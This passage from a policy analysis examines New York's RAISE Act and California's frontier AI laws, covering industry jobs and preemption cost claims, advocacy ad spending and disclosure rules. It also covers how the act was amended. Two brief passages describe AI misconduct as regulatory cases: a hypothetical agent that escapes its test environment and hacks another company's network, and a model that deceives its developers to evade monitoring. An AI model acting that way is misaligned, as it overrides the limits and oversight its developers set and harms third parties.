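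New York's June 2025 text required a protocol covering safeguards, cybersecurity and testing, with senior staff responsible for compliance. Developers had to review the protocol every year and keep their test records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. Incident reports needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a "short and plain statement" of what had happened.

The version of the act that the legislature passed did not require external review or third-party audits. American Innovators Network warned that compliance could require external review, and McKay reported that the act demanded third-party audits.

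American Innovators Network also argued both that the act duplicated safeguards many developers already had and that its costs would crush start-ups. These claims are hard to reconcile. If large developers already had most of the safeguards, the act would have cost them little extra, and most of the start-ups that lacked them fell outside the act.

California's committee had used the first of these points to support SB 1047, writing that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. A legal duty can still add something, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive. The RAISE Act also prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required.

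New York's legislature later gave its own reasons in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It said that it wanted more transparency and that safety would partly depend on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Without being told to, the agent leaves the test environment and breaks into another company's network. Under the June 2025 text, this could be a safety incident, because the model acted autonomously "other than at the request of a user". The developer would then have to decide whether the event was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a similar attack that caused $1 billion of damage.

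If the break-in qualified as a reportable incident, the developer would have had 72 hours to inform the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The report would not have prevented the break-in, but officials could have warned other companies or asked to see the developer's safety protocol. The benefit would have depended on whether those officials had the staff and knowledge to act on the report. If the developer decided that the break-in did not qualify, officials might never have heard of it.

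New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, so AI incidents disclosed in 2026 cannot show how well its reporting rule works. California's SB 53 already required reports in 2026, but a company's public disclosure of an incident does not establish whether that law was useful or unnecessary. The company might have disclosed the incident anyway, and incidents that companies keep secret are missing from the public record. A proper test would compare the content and timing of companies' reports to the state with those of their public disclosures.

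The paperwork argument is strongest against the safety protocols, which could become a formality if nobody checks them. Incident reporting takes little work and gives officials information they might not otherwise receive, so the argument is weak there.

### Jobs and investment

An AI Alliance advertisement against the RAISE Act cited 400,000 high-tech jobs. The Alliance's campaign page does not repeat that figure or give a source for it. The page cites more than 40,000 "AI or AI-adjacent jobs" in New York City and links to a page of the New York City Economic Development Corporation. American Innovators Network warned that "hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs were at risk, but its page gives no source.

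The larger number probably covers the whole technology sector. If both numbers referred to the same area, AI jobs would make up about a tenth of the total. A broad definition of high-tech jobs could include an accountant at an online retailer, and the act would have imposed no duties on that retailer.

The act covered only large developers. Even the 40,000 figure is not a count of jobs at those companies, and neither campaign said how many New Yorkers worked for them.

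The Alliance's own figures suggest that most AI start-ups were outside the act. According to its campaign page, 71 per cent of New York City's AI start-ups worked on applications, which usually rely on models that other companies trained. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on others' models are not frontier developers under the amended act. They would not have been large developers under the original text either.

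Opponents in California used similar figures. NVCA told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that more than 4,200 of the state's AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that SB 1047 might drive some of them away. That is an average of about $38 million each, well below the $100 million that a company had to spend on compute for a single new model before the bill applied. Some start-ups had raised far more than the average, and the best-funded could afford to train such a model, but the bill would have imposed no direct duties on most of the 4,200.

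A covered company that moved its researchers to Texas would also have had to follow New York's rules if it kept its New York customers. Giving up those customers as well would probably have cost far more than complying.

The Alliance's argument about indirect job losses was more plausible. If the act discouraged large developers from publishing their weights, start-ups would lose free models they could adapt, and some might have to pay for a closed model or use an older one. The Alliance predicted that providers would respond by prohibiting New York companies from using their open models.

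Such a prohibition might not have worked, because anyone in New York could still have downloaded the weights in breach of the licence, and the model would then have been operating in the state. A company that wanted certainty might have withheld the model everywhere, which would have hurt start-ups outside New York as much as those inside it. Either way, the indirect argument depends on how many models the ban on unreasonable risk would have kept closed.

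In California, Senator Wiener replied that SB 1047 would help the industry grow. In his statement to the Assembly committee, he argued that CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, would let start-ups and researchers take part in developing large models. The committee added that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs" for start-ups that wanted to train large models. Neither claim included a jobs forecast, so the supporters did not prove that the effect would be positive, though the opponents' totals were not estimates of losses either.

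### The cost of different state laws

A company that operates nationwide may have to comply with as many as fifty sets of state rules, which would mean paying lawyers to track them and perhaps changing its product for each state. In Reason (2025), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics argued that a patchwork of AI rules could impose substantial costs without protecting consumers as intended. Opponents of the state safety bills often concluded that Congress should override such laws.

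They had some support from history. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress has preempted state technology laws mainly for three purposes: to stop conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep states from imposing their preferences on the rest of the country, and to use federal expertise. But Congress has usually replaced the state laws with a federal rule. This history therefore supports a national safety standard better than it supports having no standard.

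The best-known estimate of the costs comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted in its report on the estimate. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. He added two amounts:

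| Step | Cheaper government contracts | Higher tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years | Projected US economic output of $43.9 trillion in 2035 |
| Assumed gain | 15% higher productivity for workers using AI × 20% more use of AI = 3% | 1.5% higher output by 2035 because of AI |
| Share reaching the government | All of it | 17.3% |
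| Result | $39 billion | $114 billion in 2035, and $561 billion over the ten years |

Nearly all of the $600 billion comes from the tax revenue, and that part of the calculation is seriously flawed. The 1.5 per cent comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated how much AI would increase productivity and output, not the effect of preemption. CCIA credited preemption with the whole gain, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 unless Congress overrode the states.

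Let *s* be the share of AI's economic gain that state laws would prevent. The extra tax revenue from preemption would then be:

*Extra revenue = s × $561 billion*

CCIA's result requires *s* to be 1, meaning that state laws would prevent the entire gain. If they prevented a twentieth of it, the extra revenue would be about $28 billion. Wagener argued that state laws would push most, but not all, of the domestic benefits of AI beyond the ten-year period, and he did not estimate the delay.

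The two halves of the estimate are also inconsistent. For government contracts, CCIA assumed that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20 per cent. If AI's economic gains grew in proportion to its use, preemption would account for one-sixth of the total gain (0.2 / 1.2). That would reduce the extra tax revenue to about $94 billion and the whole estimate to about $133 billion. Even this smaller estimate depends on the 20 per cent figure, for which CCIA gave no evidence.

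CCIA's figure for government contracts also depends on what "20 per cent more use" means. If half of all workers already use AI, a 20 per cent increase brings the share to 60 per cent, a rise of only ten percentage points. That would halve both the productivity gain, from 3 per cent to 1.5, and the savings. CCIA also assumed that competition would force contractors to pass the entire gain on to the government.

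Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. That estimate assumed a larger productivity gain for workers, 25 per cent instead of 15, but much less extra tax revenue, $204 billion instead of $561 billion. The May version added the same $120 billion to the economy each year, while November's assumed the gain would grow to $659 billion a year by 2035. Both attributed the full economic gain from AI to preemption, so the higher estimate did not reflect new evidence about state laws.

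The estimate is also of little use to lawmakers considering frontier safety bills. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using a list last updated on 10 July. Newsom signed SB 53 in September and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, so neither could have been among the 131. Both acts apply only to developers of the largest models, whereas a law on one use of AI might affect thousands of companies.

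The US Chamber of Commerce based its own cost estimate on a different kind of law. Jordan Crenshaw, who writes on technology policy for the Chamber, cited a study predicting that Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law deals partly with algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment of people by automated systems. It affects many businesses that use AI, so its predicted effects cannot simply be applied to a law for frontier developers.

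Supporters of state laws replied that the costs were small compared with the companies' resources. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article answering two advocates of preemption, argued that trillion-dollar companies would absorb the cost and that preemption's supporters had not tried to estimate it. The article called the choice between a national law and a patchwork of state laws false, because there was almost no lasting federal AI law to replace the state ones. It expected the competition between American and Chinese technology companies to end in a rough tie with or without these costs.

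Different state laws are most expensive when they contradict each other. CCIA gave the example of a contractor that must certify one model for California and another for New York. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not create that conflict. For example, a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline. Meeting the shorter deadline adds some cost, but it does not require the developer to build two models.

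### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

Companies continued to release open-weight models after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one example, although a Chinese company's decision is weak evidence about how California law affects American developers.

These releases are evidence against the claim that publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents must end open release. They do not settle the argument about liability for later misuse, because SB 53 does not prohibit releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. No state has tested the disputed clauses in practice, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York repealed and replaced the RAISE Act's original article before it took effect.

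It is also too early to judge the predictions about New York's jobs. Companies may have moved staff in anticipation of the law, but a fall in AI employment would not by itself prove that the law caused it. Researchers would need to compare companies covered by the law with similar ones that are not, and New York with other states.

On the cost of different state laws, New York's amendments to the RAISE Act brought its rules for frontier developers closer to California's SB 53 without a federal order. The amended act uses the same $500 million revenue test as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* predicted that the amendments would leave the two states with largely similar frameworks. Other states could still choose different rules.

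Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, after CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported this and noted that the $600 billion estimate rested on CCIA's own assumptions.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would originally have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would allow state laws that are more protective. Companies would then have a national minimum standard but could still face stricter rules in some states.

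## Advocacy advertising and what is disclosed about who pays

In late 2025, the AI Alliance ran advertisements against New York's RAISE Act that cost an estimated $17,000 to $25,000. Dues from its corporate members probably paid for them, but public evidence does not confirm this, and no known record shows that a university contributed. Super PACs later spent hundreds of times as much on the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the State Assembly. Super PACs have to report their donors, so it is easier to find out who paid for their advertisements than who paid for the Alliance's.

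### How an issue advertisement works

An issue advertisement argues for or against a policy instead of promoting a product or a candidate. On a social network, the advertiser writes a short message, chooses an audience by traits such as location or age, and usually links to a web page with a longer argument.

Advertisers often most want to influence someone other than the people who see the advertisement. By November 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, and the next decision was Governor Hochul's. Residents who saw an advertisement could write to her office, and her staff could see it themselves or read about it in the press. Even if nobody wrote, the campaign would show her that an organisation cared enough about the act to spend money on it.

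Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to complete an authorisation process and add a verified "Paid for by" line to such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then keeps each advertisement for seven years in its Ad Library, a public archive that shows the spending, reach and funder, according to Meta's *Ad Library tools*.

Information about whom an advertiser tried to reach is harder to find. Meta keeps it in a separate research dataset, which it updates on the first of each month with advertisements published up to the 21st of the previous month. An advertisement that first ran on 23 November 2025 would have missed the December update and entered the dataset on 1 January 2026, thirteen days after Hochul signed the act.

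### The advertisements against the RAISE Act

The AI Alliance's advertisements began on 23 November 2025, more than five months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act and 26 days before Hochul signed it. The Verge reported on 23 December that they were titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". The Alliance claimed that the act would slow a technology sector with 400,000 high-tech jobs, but that figure gives little information about the companies the act covered. The Alliance also invited readers to "champion a future where AI development is open, trustworthy, and strengthens the Empire State".

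This text opposes the act without calling for a veto. On its campaign page, the AI Alliance told readers that Hochul could sign the act, veto it or send it back to the legislature for amendments. The advertisements were consistent with either a veto or amendments.

The advertisements probably linked to the Alliance's campaign page, although The Verge does not report where they led. The page answers eight questions about the act. Only one is about jobs and investment, and much of the rest concerns open-source developers. The difference in emphasis between the advertisements and the page makes sense, because almost anyone can understand a warning about jobs, but few Facebook users have an opinion on model weights.

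The text quoted by The Verge does not mention universities either. A New Yorker who saw the advertisement would have had to look up the AI Alliance's members to learn that Cornell or NYU belonged to it. The universities' names may have helped the Alliance with lawmakers and journalists who already knew of their membership, but they could have done little to persuade the wider public.

The Verge asked nine member universities and engineering schools whether they knew they had inadvertently been part of the campaign. Eight did not respond, and Northeastern responded but had not provided a comment by publication. Some press offices may not have known about the advertisements, and others may have preferred not to discuss them. The Verge published the article two days before Christmas and did not say how long the universities had to reply. Their silence is not evidence that they supported or opposed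 the advertisements.

The Verge's article opens by attributing the spending to "a group of tech companies and academic institutions". This fairly describes the Alliance's membership, but a reader could take it to mean that universities helped to pay, and the article contains no evidence that they did.

### Cost, reach and persuasion

The Verge's estimate of $17,000 to $25,000 is a range because Meta's library does not give exact amounts. In a guide to its data, Facebook (2021) listed spending bands such as $5,000 to $10,000 and $10,000 to $50,000. None of those bands matches the estimate, so the reporter probably added up several advertisements, or Meta has since made the bands narrower. The estimate covers only spending on Meta's services and leaves out any advertising on other platforms and the cost of designing the campaign and writing the page.

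The advertisements cost an estimated $17,000 to $25,000, no more than half of what one large company paid in annual dues to the AI Alliance Association. According to The Verge, they may have reached more than two million people. If so, they cost at most $8.50 per thousand people on the low estimate and $12.50 on the high one.

The Verge does not specify whether two million is the number of people who saw the advertisements. The figure could instead be "potential reach", Facebook's estimate of how many people were eligible to see an advertisement. It could also be impressions, which count how often an advertisement appeared, including repeat views by the same person (Meta, 2021). If there were two million impressions and each person saw the advertisements four times on average, the Alliance reached only 500,000 people, at a cost of $34 to $50 per thousand people.

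Even an exact count of viewers would not measure persuasion. Suppose two million people did see the advertisements. If one in a hundred changed their mind, the Alliance won over 20,000 people for about a dollar each. If one in ten thousand did, it won over 200 people for about $85 to $125 each. To measure how many people the advertisements persuaded, a researcher would have to show them to a randomly chosen group and compare its opinions with those of a similar group that had not seen them.

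Experiments of this kind on election advertising have mostly found small effects. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, the advertisements only slightly changed what people thought of the candidates and how they planned to vote.

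In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on how Americans vote in general elections was zero. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

Most New Yorkers probably had no firm partisan view of the RAISE Act, which made it more like a ballot measure than a general election. The Alliance's advertisements may therefore have persuaded more people than a typical presidential advertisement does. But support for the act was 84 per cent in polls, according to San Francisco Public Press, so the advertisements would have had to persuade a great many people to turn the public against it.

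Officials may react to advertising even if voters don't. Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) while negotiating the amendments. He complained that well-financed organisations had come to New York and paid for online advertisements and text messages against the act. In the published remarks, he names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz but not the AI Alliance.

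The American Innovators Network, one of the groups supported by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's deadline, at least four times what the Alliance spent on Meta's services. The network also sent text messages. Gounardes's account is good evidence that the combined campaigns put pressure on him, but it does not show whether he would have noticed if the Alliance had stayed out.

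### Super PACs and the Bores campaign

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, while Hochul was still considering his bill. Two networks of super PACs then made the race a contest over AI regulation.

Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, opposed Bores. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Think Big, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

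Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, although Public First had spent almost twice as much for him as its rival had spent against him, so the result is hard to attribute to money alone. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, published the day before the vote, Michigan Public judged that the many advertisements, mailers and texts had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. It is unclear whether he would have done better or worse without the attacks and the attention they brought him.

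The table compares these sums with the cost of the advertisements about the RAISE Act itself.

| Organisation | Purpose | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Meta advertisements against the RAISE Act, 2025 | $17,000–25,000 (estimate) |
| American Innovators Network | Digital advertisements against the RAISE Act, 2025 | More than $100,000 |
| Guardrails Alliance | First advertisements for Bores, June 2026 | $250,000 |
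| Leading the Future | Campaign against Bores | About $8 million |
| Public First | Campaign for Bores | $15 million |
| Leading the Future | All 2026 races | At least $54 million |
| Public First | All 2026 races | More than $63 million |

Leading the Future spent at least 320 times as much against Bores as the AI Alliance spent on its advertisements against his bill. The Alliance wanted to influence a single decision by a governor, while Leading the Future wanted to influence who would write future laws. Molly White, an independent researcher quoted by Michigan Public, thought that a single junior member of Congress would have had little effect on AI regulation and that both networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

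Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it considered them a better place to build candidates' name recognition and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. The group seems to have believed that advertising works best in primaries, which fits Kalla and Broockman's findings.

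Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in Politico (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*) that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. One exception was Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future. It put $4.8 million into Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina through two campaign arms, and she lost a seat that had looked safe for Republicans.

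The networks' success rates are a poor guide to their influence. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Electing someone also does not guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

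The Bores race also affected named donors. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, though he had given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Employees and political allies could pressure these men because their donations were public. If a company had paid for the AI Alliance's advertisements without appearing in any record, its employees could not have pressured it in the same way.

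Academics also helped fund advertising on the other side. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours regulation, bought $250,000 of advertisements for Bores in June 2026. Wimbish, a reporter at The American Prospect, lists the American Association of University Professors among its funders. The association represents faculty members, not universities, so its decision to fund the group does not bind Cornell or NYU. None of the AI Alliance's member universities is known to have chosen to fund the RAISE Act advertisements.

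Meta, a co-founder of the Alliance, separately put $65 million into two super PACs, mostly to support technology-friendly candidates in California and oppose AI legislation it considered burdensome, according to San Francisco Public Press, which cites Politico. That is at least 2,600 times the estimated cost of the Alliance's advertisements.

Some organisations in these networks can advertise without naming their donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explained that one of them is Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future. The American Edge Project, a non-profit that Meta helped to launch in 2020, has also advertised against stricter rules for American technology companies. These groups campaign on policy and raise money from companies, so they resemble the AI Alliance Association more closely than a super PAC does. Readers of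 their advertisements cannot easily find out which companies fund them.

Supporters of regulation use a similar structure. Public First Action, a non-profit, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic publicly announced a $20 million contribution in February 2026, but smaller donors to such a non-profit may be harder to identify.

### Who paid for the AI Alliance's advertisements

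#### The "Paid for by" line

The simplest first check is Meta's "Paid for by" line, which names the person or organisation responsible for running an advertisement. It could show whether the Association, the Community or someone else placed the Alliance's advertisements. The Verge attributes the advertisements to the AI Alliance without quoting the line. Under Meta's seven-year rule, the line should remain in the company's ad library until late 2032.

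The line does not identify who funded the organisation it names. If the Association placed the advertisements, for example, the line would not show which companies had paid dues. Meta helped found the Alliance and sold the advertising space, so it may have been on both sides of the transaction.

#### New York's lobbying reports

New York's lobbying rules could lead to more disclosure, but only if the advertisements counted as lobbying. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, a message to the public is grassroots lobbying if it concerns a government action such as a bill, takes a clear position on it and contains a "call to action". The Alliance's advertisements met the first two conditions but may not have contained a call to action.

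An organisation makes a call to action when it encourages people to contact a public official, gives them an official's contact details, or provides a petition or similar message to send. Inviting readers to champion open AI is not a call to action in this sense. The text of the Alliance's campaign page does not ask readers to write to Hochul either, though a petition or contact form on the page would have counted as a call to action.

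Under this definition, the Alliance may have campaigned against the act without having to report any of the cost. But Holtzman Vogel's *Grassroots Lobbying in New York* warns that well-meaning organisations "can easily cross that line" into reportable lobbying. The regulations specifically include the cost of sponsoring social media posts.

If the advertisements did count as lobbying, a sponsor that expected to spend more than $5,000 a year on lobbying would have had to report every two months on the bills it lobbied on, how much it spent and whom it paid for any expense above $75, according to the New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists*. The report for November and December 2025 was due on 15 January 2026, almost four weeks after Hochul signed the act. It could have informed the public about the campaign, but too late to affect her decision.

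The state requires some organisations to name their funders as well. An organisation that lobbies on its own behalf must do so if it meets two conditions over the relevant period:

- It spent more than $15,000 on lobbying in New York.
- That lobbying made up at least 3 per cent of its total spending.

The advertisements alone would have satisfied the first condition. The second, the 3 per cent test, depends on the Association's total budget. If the Association spent $25,000 on the advertisements and nothing else on lobbying in New York, it would have met the test only with a total budget of $833,333 or less ($25,000 / 0.03). If it spent $17,000, the limit would be $566,667. An association with a larger budget could have run the same advertisements without naming anyone. The Association's letter to legislative leaders in June 2025 may have added to its lobbying costs, which would raise these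 limits.

An organisation that meets both conditions must name each source that gave more than $2,500, but the rules treat membership dues differently from other contributions. According to New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Intent and Purpose*, the state lowered the spending threshold from $50,000 to $15,000 in 2016, and the threshold for naming a source from $5,000 to $2,500. At the same time, it stopped requiring organisations to disclose how much they received in dues, although they still had to identify who paid the dues.

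For a donation that is not dues and that the donor did not set aside for lobbying in New York, New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Definitions* gives this formula:

*Reportable amount = donation × (New York lobbying / total spending)*

If an association spends $500,000 in total, including $25,000 on lobbying in New York, it would report 5 per cent of a company's general donation, so a $50,000 donation would appear as $2,500. If the company gave the $50,000 specifically for lobbying in New York, the full amount would appear. If it paid the $50,000 as dues, the association would list it at $0 under the *Contribution Reporting Requirements* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations.

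That zero means that the company paid dues, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the company paid nothing. The smallest companies in the AI Alliance Association would not be listed if they paid only their $1,250 dues. A university that joined the Community for free and gave no money would not be listed either, so a complete filing would be a good test of whether any university had contributed more than $2,500.

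A registered 501(c)(3) charity is also exempt from disclosing its funding sources under these rules, however much it lobbies. If the Community placed the advertisements, its donors could stay anonymous. Other organisations can ask the state to keep a source secret if naming it could lead to threats or reprisals, but IBM or Meta would struggle to make that case because they publicly founded the Alliance.

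Neither The Verge nor San Francisco Public Press cites a state filing by the Alliance. One may still exist, especially since the Association has used several names. The state keeps these reports public for three years.

Companies' own filings are easier to find. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Meta's lobbying under its own name shows that it was interested in the act, but not that it paid for the Alliance's advertisements.

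#### Federal lobbying reports

Federal lobbying reports mainly cover contacts with Congress and federal agencies, so they are not designed to reveal a campaign about a state law, though they may include its cost. Filers choose among three accounting methods, two of which use tax-law definitions that count work on state legislation as lobbying. Filers using either of those two methods report state and federal lobbying as a single total.

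That total would show little about what a campaign cost or who paid for it. Filers round it to the nearest $10,000, so an organisation that spent $17,000 on a campaign and nothing else would report $20,000. An organisation with other spending would report only the combined sum. It would not have to list the members whose dues paid for the work.

Similar names can also cause confusion in the federal register. A search for the AI Alliance could return a report from a different organisation, The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), whose chief executive signed it on 20 January 2026.

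#### Tax returns and the treatment of dues

American non-profits file a public tax return called Form 990. A trade association that collects dues and lobbies reports its total dues and total lobbying spending, so the Association's return would show roughly how much of its income it spent on lobbying that year. The advertisements would probably count as lobbying, because the tax definition for trade associations covers attempts to influence the general public on legislative matters and, unlike New York's rules, does not explicitly require a call to action.

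If the Association reported less than $17,000 of lobbying on its tax return for the period, it probably either did not pay for the advertisements or did not treat them as lobbying. A larger total would be less conclusive, because the return does not list individual campaigns. The return also does not name donors. Since 2020, trade associations have not had to give donors' names even to the tax authorities, and charities that do provide them can leave them out of the public copy.

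The return may also be filed long after the campaign. An organisation whose financial year ended in December 2025 ordinarily had until May 2026 to file, but an automatic extension moves the deadline to mid-November.

Under section 162(e) of the tax code, member companies cannot deduct the part of their dues that an association spends on lobbying. The association must either tell members what share that is or pay a tax itself. The AI Alliance includes a notice about the deduction limit on the Association's page.

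Suppose a company pays $50,000 in dues and the association estimates that 40 per cent will go on lobbying. The company cannot deduct that $20,000, so it pays an extra $4,200 in tax at the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent. The association gives the percentage in a notice that it sends only to its members, and the notice need not mention New York or an advertisement. A university that belongs only to the Community pays no dues, so it would not receive a notice.

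#### Could the charity have paid?

The federal limits on charity lobbying do not rule out a charity running the advertisements. A charity that chooses the spending cap described earlier may use up to a quarter of it for grassroots lobbying. One with a budget of $500,000 would have a total cap of $100,000 and a grassroots cap of $25,000, which equals the highest estimate for the Alliance's campaign. Under the rules that go with the cap, a message generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it includes a call to action. If the advertisements had none, the Community might have been able to pay for them without using any of its allowance.

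This matters to the universities because the Community is the arm they joined. If the Community paid, the charity they belong to funded the campaign, but the money might have come from its corporate members rather than from the universities.

The Association is more likely to have paid for the advertisements, because it handles the Alliance's lobbying and signed the June 2025 letter against the act. The AI Alliance also states that "dues fund policy and advocacy", but it says this about later plans, so the statement is weaker evidence of who paid for a campaign in November 2025. A single company could also have made a special donation or bought the advertisements on the Alliance's behalf.

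A university could have contributed to the advertising campaign against the RAISE Act by donating money or by joining the Association as a paying member, but no known record shows that any did. The Association and the Community share some staff, so a university's unpaid work for the Community may indirectly have supported the organisation that ran the advertisements. The university has reason to ask how the Alliance divides its costs, though unpaid work is not the same as paying for the campaign.

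## What the lobbying changed in the laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. By March 2026, when Governor Hochul signed the amendments she had negotiated, the act had lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and its maximum penalties had fallen by 90 percent. The AI Alliance had attacked the ban, but so had other opponents, and most of the new wording comes from California's SB 53. Public evidence does not establish that the Alliance caused any of the changes. The industry lost several contests over state AI laws in 2025 and 2026, including one by a vote of 99 to 1.

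### The RAISE Act before and after

New York's governors have unusual power to rewrite bills. By tradition, legislators hold a bill they have passed until the governor asks for it, so a controversial bill can wait until the end of the year, according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. In 2023, for example, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June, and Hochul requested and vetoed it on 22 December. If the governor and legislators agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes the changes separately, as a chapter amendment.

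Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on 19 December 2025. The state Senate passed the chapter amendment by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March.

The table compares the June 2025 bill with the enacted text, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The AI Alliance proposed no amendments, so its wishes in the last column are inferred from the objections in its June 2025 letter and on its campaign page.

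| Subject | June 2025 bill | Enacted law | AI Alliance's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | Banned | Not banned | Objected; succeeded |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million of compute | No special rule | Objected; succeeded |
| Reportable incidents | Include theft or unauthorised use that clearly increases the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that cause death or injury | Objected to reporting unauthorised use; largely succeeded |
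| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | Objected; failed |
| Internal use of models | Covered, except for developing and testing them | Covered, with regular risk summaries | Complained that there was no exception; failed |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | Called compute a bad measure of risk; failed |
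| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Objected to a test based on compute spending; partly succeeded |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Called them steep; lawmakers reduced them |
| University research | Exempt | Exempt for universities in New York State | Criticised the exemption; failed |
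| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | Mentioned the date without objecting |

The Alliance asked the legislature in June 2025 to stop the bill, but did not succeed. Its clearest gain was the removal of the release ban. The June bill had also required developers to put in place safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that requirement was removed too.

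Instead, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow its own framework. A developer that releases a model above a certain level of risk therefore breaks the law only if it had promised not to. Developers can change their promises as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

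**Incident reports.** The enacted law kept the 72-hour deadline for disclosing safety incidents, although Hochul had proposed a longer one and The Verge reported that she had lengthened it. The change to the definition of an incident was more important. The June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, for example because the model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the enacted law, a theft counts as an incident only once it has led to death or bodily injury, when a warning is much less useful.

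Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The revenue test exempts some developers from most of the law and brings in others. The June bill would have imposed its full duties on a start-up that had spent $2 billion on training frontier models but earned only $50 million a year. Under the law, that start-up has to publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

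A company with $1 billion in revenue that trained a model above the compute threshold for $60 million would have had no duties under the June bill, because the model cost too little. That company is now fully covered. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, more companies will be in the same position.

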